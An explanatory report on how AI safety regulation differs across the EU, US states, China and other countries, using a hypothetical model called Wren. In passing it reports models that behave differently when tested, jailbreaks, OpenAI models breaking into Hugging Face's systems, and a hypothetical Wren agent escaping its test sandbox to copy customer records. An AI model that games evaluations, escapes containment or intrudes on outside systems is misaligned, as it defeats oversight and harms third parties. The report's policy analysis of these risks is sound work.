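# How state competition and regional priorities shape AI safety standards

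## What an AI safety standard is and how it reaches a user

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is any requirement on how safe an AI system must be, or on how someone must show that it is safe. Parliaments write some standards into law, standards bodies publish others as technical documents, and the companies that build AI systems set many for themselves. The same chatbot may be covered by a statute on sexual images of children, a voluntary document on risk management, and its maker's own list of forbidden uses.

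A few companies build the AI systems that people use in most countries. OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, argued in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that only a small number of countries can develop frontier models (the most capable models of their time) and that the rest must adapt what others have built. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it offers governments adapted versions of its products. States and the European Union (EU) still set the rules. A jurisdiction's laws, guidance, standards and enforcement practice make up its regime, and a single model may serve people under dozens of different regimes.

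When regimes differ, what the user gets could depend on the regime where the user lives, the one where the developer has its offices, or the strictest one among the developer's markets. If none of them determines it, the company's own policy does.

### From a model to a service

Developers of earlier AI systems mostly trained each one for a single task, such as scoring loan applications, and tested it on examples with known answers. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and businesses can build it into many products. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to how the models are trained. A language model learns by predicting missing words in ordinary text, and the internal representation it forms is also useful for tasks on which nobody trained it. Other people can then fine-tune the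 model, which means training it a little further on new examples, without knowing how the original developer built it. The developer, in turn, may not know what they are doing with it.

Suppose a company in California builds an assistant called Wren. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides such work into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the product after release.

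Wren's developer first gathers text and images, largely from the internet, and filters them. Leaving out certain virology papers, for instance, may make the model less able to help with a dangerous experiment. Pre-training then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers are unlikely to repeat this stage for each country. A safeguard is any measure that limits what a system will do or who may use it. Only the developer can change safeguards at this stage, and any material it leaves out is missing for users everywhere.

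Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer the raters preferred. Most safety training happens at this point. The developer trains Wren to refuse certain requests, attacks it with trick prompts known as jailbreaks, and trains it again on the attacks that worked. The refusals are stored in the weights, so copies of the model include them, but they are far from dependable. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The developer controls this stage too, unless it sells a fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain a copy of Wren within limits the developer sets.

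Between rounds of training, and again before release, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some are fixed sets of questions. In others, called red-teaming, testers act as attackers and adapt to what they find. Outside testers may take part, but they cannot alter Wren; the developer has to act on their findings, or an authority with legal power over the developer has to make it act. The findings are less reliable than they look. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, and they warn that a red team's failure to find a danger does not show that the danger is low. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models being general-purpose. Without a defined task, testers measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, and scores on those are only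 weakly related to performance in a particular job.

So far Wren is only a model. It becomes an AI system when the developer adds a chat window, web access and other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also treats an interface as a system component in its answers to questions about the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The developer also installs filters, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model replies, and gives the model standing instructions. These can conflict with what a business customer or a user asks for, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a "chain of command" for resolving the conflict. Filters and instructions matter a great deal for regional differences because a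 developer can vary them by country without changing the weights.

Then the developer releases Wren. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may take and modify. If people reach Wren only through the developer's own app, the developer controls every safeguard. If the developer also offers a programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, those companies can add filters and instructions, while the developer can still watch for abuse and cut a customer off. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a hosted model keeps changing it after release, using what the developer learns from real use and closing gaps that users have found.

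### Where regional differences enter

An AI model can behave differently in different countries because its weights differ. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was fine-tuning a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. The details were still open, but the version was to be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. A single unnamed source who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

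On the same day, OpenAI described what a local version may change. It wrote that language and tone may vary but the substance and balance of the facts may not, and that its "red-line principles" against uses such as mass surveillance apply in every country. OpenAI also promises that if a law forces it to leave something out of a consumer product like ChatGPT, it will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A chatbot that took the monarchy's side on disputed facts would be hard to reconcile with those limits. However, OpenAI both wrote the limits and applies them, so users largely have to trust that it follows them.

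Under agreements described in The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), OpenAI's models will run on computers in the UAE and help Abu Dhabi officials check permits and certificates against the rules. A pilot on food imports is already running. Hosting a model locally brings the computers within reach of local law, but the model can have the same weights as the one used in California.

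Filters and settings can also differ between countries. Albergotti reported that ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE and that OpenAI would adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of minors. According to DW, X announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Whether Grok would generate such an image would therefore depend on the user's country.

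xAI did not name the jurisdictions, according to Pakistan Today (2026), so outsiders could not check the company's reading of each country's law. Nor did the announced restrictions work everywhere at first. The Associated Press, in a report that ran as PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026), found the image-editing tool still open to free users the next morning, and a free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis.

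Access is a third difference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists France and Kenya but not mainland China. OpenAI keeps a separate list for its API and treats any place missing from that list as unsupported. People who use the services from unsupported places risk losing their accounts, and OpenAI will block users who pay from an unlisted country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Even in a supported country, a developer may limit some functions to customers whose identity it has checked.

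Finally, a product may not reach a country at all. The developer may decide not to release it there, or the government may block it, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok over the images.

### Who writes the rules and what happens on a breach

Governments pass laws on AI and enforce them. AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are mostly public bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring experts together to agree on technical documents. Developers build the models and decide how to release them. Deployers are the businesses and public agencies that use a model, for example in a bank's help desk or a school.

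The instruments that these actors produce differ in force:

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and regulators acting under their authority | Everyone in its scope, often including foreign companies that sell in the country | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a product, a block on the service |
| Guidance | Ministries, regulators, international bodies | Nobody directly | No penalty of its own, though a regulator may read the law in the same way |
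| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Those who adopt it, and those whom a law or contract obliges to follow it | Loss of a certificate or contract; a legal penalty only where a law requires compliance |
| Evaluation | Developers, institutes, laboratories, academics | Nobody by itself, since it supplies evidence | A poor result may delay a release or prompt an authority to act |
| Company policy | The developer | The developer's staff, and its customers through the terms of use | For a customer, a suspended account; for the developer, usually only what it imposes on itself |

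In trade law, the word "standard" has a narrower meaning than it does here. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade distinguishes technical regulations, which are compulsory, from standards, which a recognised body approves but producers need not follow. A technical standard in this sense becomes legally binding only when a law or contract refers to it. Someone must then check whether the product meets it. The US International Trade Administration describes this step, called conformity assessment, as including laboratory tests, certification, and reviews of a manufacturer's quality management. If an evaluation measured how often Wren gives dangerous advice, a conformity assessment would compare that figure with a requirement, provided one existed.

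Guidance can shape behaviour without binding anyone. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, passes on guidelines about what counts as an AI system under the AI Act and notes that they are not legally binding. Bengio and colleagues classify China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as voluntary guidance.

Company policy covers much of what the law does not yet regulate in frontier models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and commits to certain steps if a model acquires them. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues compared with others, Meta would not release a model if the risk was "high" and would stop developing it if the risk was "critical". Each company chooses its own thresholds. Outsiders have no established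 way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Research on earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

The AI Act distinguishes several roles to which its rules apply. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "placing on the market" as making a system or model available in the Union for the first time, wherever its developer is.

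Lawmakers also have to choose between regulating the model and regulating its uses. Wang and colleagues favour regulating uses, arguing that a children's story and a legal brief may come from the same model but carry quite different risks. They also argue that rules for the model tend to rest on technical measures, such as the computing power used in training, which are poor proxies for harm. A government that regulates uses can address deployers in its own territory, but those deployers cannot repair a fault in the model's weights if only a foreign developer can change them.

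### Wren in France, China and Kenya

When Wren's developer opens its app to users in France, it places the system on the EU market and becomes a provider under the AI Act. European authorities can demand changes, but the developer has to make them, either in settings that apply only in Europe or in the model that everyone uses. Changing the model for everyone would be an example of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. A French insurer that builds a claims assistant on Wren's API can tighten the assistant's filters and instructions. If the insurer puts the assistant on the market under its own name, it is the provider of that system.

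The developer does not offer Wren in China. Somebody in Shanghai who reaches it through a foreign account gets the safeguards of whatever country the account appears to be in, until the developer notices and suspends the account. Most people there will use a Chinese assistant, whose developer sets the safeguards under Chinese rules. If Wren's developer has also published a version with downloadable weights, a Chinese company can retrain that version and offer it as its own product, and that company and the Chinese authorities then decide what it refuses.

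In Kenya the app is available in its general form. A Nairobi firm that uses the API for a farming advice service can add instructions and a Swahili filter, but it cannot alter the weights. The Kenyan government could pass a law that the developer must obey to keep operating there, negotiate for a local version as the UAE has done, or block the service. Blocking does not require the California developer's cooperation, but it would remove the farming advice along with the risk. If the government does none of these, a user in Kenya gets the safeguards that the developer chose with other markets in mind, plus whatever the Nairobi firm has added.

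## What governments require and which risks they put first

Whether a developer must report the risks of a frontier model depends first on what triggers the law. In the EU, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the European market. In California, they depend on the computing power used to train the model and on the developer's revenue. In China, they depend on whether a company offers a generative service to the public. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. A developer may therefore have to produce a detailed risk report in one jurisdiction but have no duties for the same model in another.

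### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems largely by how they are used. It bans a few practices, sets many requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, and requires chatbot providers to make clear that users are talking to a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

Wren's developer became a provider under the Act by offering its app in France. Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if the output is for use in the Union, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

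Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely through the products built on it. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold or they learn that it will.

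Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

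Under that chapter, a signatory first writes a safety and security framework that defines which levels of risk it will accept. It must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the signatory works out how the harm could come about, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the estimate with the levels in its framework. If the risk is too high, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory shows that it could not find a qualified evaluator or that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

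Before the model goes on the market, the signatory must report its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release, it must keep watching for new risks. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines. According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory has two days to report that the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days after a death and fifteen after most other serious harm.

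CSET judges that these requirements go far beyond what the industry was doing. However, they are mainly procedural. Each signatory sets its own levels of acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's review. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge".

### Models that never leave the laboratory

The Act's dependence on the market makes it harder to apply to models that a developer uses only in-house. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the model with the broadest confirmed role was one that OpenAI used only for internal research. Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act.

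The text offers some support to both sides. "Making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer that keeps a model on its own computers in California has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

But that exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test may fall into that category if the model attacks an outside company. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties should not apply to a provider's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that the duties do apply to a model that helps to build ChatGPT. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties,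 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Until it does, the Commission's interpretation matters most. According to the FAQ, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, but enforcement will follow them. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of Euronews reporting.

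### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider with inadequate safety measures risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The office has few people for this work. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the new enforcement team had 38 members. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

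The AI Office sent its first formal questions within about a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is close to the process because his firm represents model providers before EU authorities. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives 1 September. The dates may refer to separate batches of questions.

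Accounts of the numbers also differ. According to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright. Mondaq's figure of more than thirty companies for the copyright questions is probably the total for both sets of questions. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations.

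Virkkunen said Chinese companies were among the recipients. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), and TVN24 both reported her statement, but neither independently confirmed it, named the companies or made clear whether they had to answer about safety, copyright or both. Virkkunen did name OpenAI and Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the AI Office wrote to those two after finding the documents they had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient.

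The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request unanswered if it concerns certain AI systems, though a misleading answer can bring a fine. For requests about models, however, Article 91 lets the Commission require the documents it needs, and Article 101 provides for fines on providers that do not comply. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

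### New European dates and a new ban

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, now have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives as the Act's general date. Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of Wren therefore has 16 more months to comply with the high-risk rules. The package did not postpone the duties of Wren's developer as a model provider.

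According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the same package added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to produce such material, or one where such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. These steps can include refusal training, filters and abuse detection.

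The second part of the ban would apply to an image tool like Grok. The Commission was already investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists health, safety and fundamental rights together as priorities. For frontier models, though, the Code of Practice puts weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control first.

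### The United States

The US has no comprehensive national law on AI, but Congress has acted on narrower harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

US federal policy on frontier models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump issued in June 2026, gives priority to cybersecurity. It allows developers to show certain new models to the government for security checks up to 30 days before wider release. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

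On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) attributed the phrase "morally binding" to Trump and described the Accord as legally unenforceable. An auditor could still find faults, but the Accord gives no public authority the power to make a company correct them.

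Binding duties for frontier developers come from US states. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

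A large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a model, summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them, but the report doesn't need approval. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

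California's law is clearer than the European one about internal use, but it requires less before release. A Californian developer must disclose how it assesses catastrophic risk and follow its own published framework, while Article 55 of the European law directly requires providers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*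 (October 2026).

Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and they must tell workers when AI plays a part in decisions such as hiring. Another law, from August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy by AI and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Wren's developer could comply fully with California law and still break Illinois law by advertising Wren as a therapist.

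Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to block state AI regulation for ten years. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. According to The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, a later White House framework proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace conflicting state rules.

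Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state statute, so an executive order cannot do it alone. But pressure can still lead a state to change its own law. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on high-risk AI with a narrower one that avoids the word "discrimination", and The Straits Times reports that some saw this as a response to industry complaints and the federal order.

Other federal proposals would add duties. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Another proposal would require companies to be able to shut down dangerous AI tools. Because these are only proposals, the binding rules on frontier models for a developer planning a release in December 2026 still come mainly from the states.

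### China

China also has no single AI law. Its main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that provide generative services to the public in mainland China, but not to laboratories or businesses that use a model without offering it to the public.

In China, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator. When training the model, the provider must obtain data lawfully, respect intellectual property, have consent for personal information and set rules for the people who label the data. Officials may inspect the data and algorithms. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that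 this lets regulators examine how a company trained its model, even though the law focuses on the service.

Many of the rules concern content. A service must not produce material that endangers national security, spreads false information or promotes terrorism or ethnic discrimination, among other things. The Interim Measures also require it to uphold "core socialist values". A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

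Since September 2025, providers have also had to put hidden labels in the files of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and visible labels on anything the public could mistake for the real thing. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI content. Rules on human-like companions that followed in July 2026 require reminders that the companion is not a person and forbid virtual intimate relationships for minors.

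The CAC enforces these rules. Mills reports that in April 2026 the CAC had local authorities issue warnings and correction orders to popular apps, including Jianying and Jimeng AI, for missing labels. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for serious violations. Suspension is probably a greater threat to a large developer, since a suspended service loses its Chinese users.

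China has separate guidance on frontier risks. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. It lists risks including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and gives no independent evaluator a legal right to enter a laboratory. This reading is more convincing than Mills's claim that the framework "mandates" controls, because Zhao distinguishes it from the binding measures and version 2.0 was also voluntary.

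A Chinese developer may face a penalty if its public chatbot produces forbidden political content, but the framework creates no penalty for ignoring signs that a model is deceiving its testers. Chinese officials have nevertheless begun to pay attention to the second problem. On 1 September, the CAC warned about frontier models that get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. In July, TC260 issued a practice guide on using AI agents securely, and in September it consulted on another guide on developing them, but neither is a mandatory standard.

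### Six other governments

Most governments have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. The measures of the six governments below range from a law with a computing threshold to a strategy with no legal force.

| Country | Binding or not | First priority | Treatment of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, binding since January 2026; fines of up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Industrial growth together with public trust | Risk assessment and management for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
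| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025, a law without penalties | Research and wider use | No specific duties; the government may investigate harms and issue guidance |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines of 2025, voluntary; binding rules on labelling synthetic media since February 2026 | Adoption, then deepfakes | No approval before release; existing laws apply to harm |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024; it needs the Chamber of Deputies and the president to become law | Fundamental rights | The Senate's text includes duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
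| United Kingdom | No general AI law; existing regulators apply existing law | National security, in its frontier policy | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers |
| Kenya | National AI Strategy 2025–2030, without legal force; data protection law binds AI services | Local data, skills and infrastructure | No specific duties |

South Korea has come closest to the European and Californian approach, but its maximum fine is only about $20,000. The UK, by contrast, has considerable expertise in testing but no statute that requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026).

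Kenya's priorities follow from its position as a user of foreign models. Its strategy focuses on data, skills and infrastructure, which may be a sensible use of limited public money, but it does not require Wren's developer to test the model in Swahili.

### Whether "safety" means the same thing

The US, the EU and China all use the word "safety", but Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that these governments apply it to such different things that they are not really regulating the same object. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the shared vocabulary hides the lack of a common thing to measure.

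They tested this on official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, a US executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program recorded which terms appeared together within a 15-word window. It then built a network for each jurisdiction, linking the terms that often appeared together.

To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two terms x and y,

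NPMI = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of windows that contain x and p(x, y) the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means that the two appear together as often as chance would produce, and 1 that they always appear together.

In the European texts, "safety" was most strongly linked to "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it was most strongly linked to "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly linked to "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226). Guo and Zhang also looked for terms connected to other well-connected terms, which they took as a sign of how each government exercises power. Conformity assessment ranked highest on this measure in the EU, education and employment in the US, and generated content and its labelling in China.

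These last results agree fairly well with the laws. The links with "safety" are much weaker evidence, particularly for the US. A 15-word window that moves one word at a time covers each word 15 times. In the published counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 American windows, so each word probably occurred only once in the processed American texts. A single sentence could therefore have produced the finding that Americans understand safety as robustness. Judging from the scores, the American network seems to be based on about 2,000 windows, compared with more than 7,000 for the EU.

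The AI Act repeats the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which would put "health" and "safety" side by side whatever the drafters had in mind. This explains the European link between the two words more simply than Guo and Zhang's view that the EU thinks of AI safety as it does of medical devices. The comparison with Chinese texts has a translation problem, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", while the English texts have a separate word for each.

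Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts do not show how officials enforce them, that their study leaves out smaller powers, and that it covers a short period. The study also ends before the events of 2026, and Trump revoked the American order it names, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. Since then, the texts have come closer on at least one subject. The European Code covers loss of control, SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, and Framework 3.0 covers models that break out of test environments. The three governments give these concerns very different legal force, but they seem to be addressing the same hazard. That makes it hard to accept Guo and Zhang's stronger claim that technical adjustment could never bring the regimes into line.

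### One frontier model under three regimes

Suppose Wren's developer has annual revenue of $2 billion, trained Wren with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in December 2026. The developer has signed the European Code. This time, a Chinese partner will also offer the model to the public in mainland China. The table shows what each regime requires.

| Step | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
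| During training | **Required:** notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations | **Required:** a published risk framework (California). **Voluntary:** federal security checks | **Required for the public service:** lawful data and labelling rules. **Voluntary:** safety checks under Framework 3.0 |
| In-house use | **Disputed** | **Required:** regular risk summaries to California's emergency office | **Not required** under the Interim Measures |
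| Before release | **Required:** documentation, evaluation and risk reduction; a model report under the Code | **Required:** a public report by release day (California) | **Required:** security assessment and filing, if the service could shape public opinion |
| Outside testing | **Required under the Code,** with exceptions | **Voluntary,** but the developer must disclose the evaluators' part | **No independent evaluator required;** officials may inspect |
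| Content | **Required:** safeguards against sexual images without consent and of children, if Wren makes images | **Not covered** by SB 53; other laws apply | **Required:** no prohibited political or other content; labels |
| After release | **Required:** monitoring and incident reports, with deadlines from the Code | **Required:** incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency (California) | **Required:** removal of illegal content, correction of the model, reports to the authorities |
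| Enforcer | AI Office | California's attorney general | CAC and other authorities |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover, here $60 million | $1 million per violation | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; the service may also face suspension |

The developer can use much of the same evidence for the European Union and California, such as tests of whether Wren helps with biological weapons, which can go into both model reports. The Chinese partner has to do largely separate work because its filing depends on training data, forbidden content and labels, and bioweapons tests don't measure whether Wren criticises the Communist Party.

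Suppose that during a pre-release test, a Wren agent escapes its closed environment and copies customer records from an outside company. Nobody is hurt. Under the European Code, the developer would have five days to report a serious cyberattack involving its model, but the developer could argue that Wren was not yet on the market and that the Act did not apply.

In California, the same event may not count as a "critical safety incident". The term mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that only found an open network connection would probably not qualify. In China, Framework 3.0 describes almost exactly this danger, but the Interim Measures do not yet apply to the partner's service because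 it has not launched.

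## How rivalry between states affects the rules they write

Governments that put few duties on AI developers often justify this by pointing to a competitor. In the United States, the competitor is China, and the argument is that a state that regulates alone falls behind. President Trump made this argument in September 2026 when he rejected calls to slow AI development. He said the US was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

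David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI "czar" and still advises him, made the case at greater length in a June 2025 speech, covered in FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*. He said that the US had to "out-innovate the competition" and that Washington should "let the private sector cook". He doubted that America would have come to dominate the internet if it had imposed hundreds or thousands of regulations on it when it was new.

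The argument depends on what a country gains by being first. Sacks said in the same speech that he would count it as a win if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's AI computing power in five years. A country that lost a few points of market share because of safety testing could win them back later. Delay harms a country much more if the first to build a sufficiently powerful system gains an advantage that nobody can match. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the goal of the US–Chinese competition in those terms.

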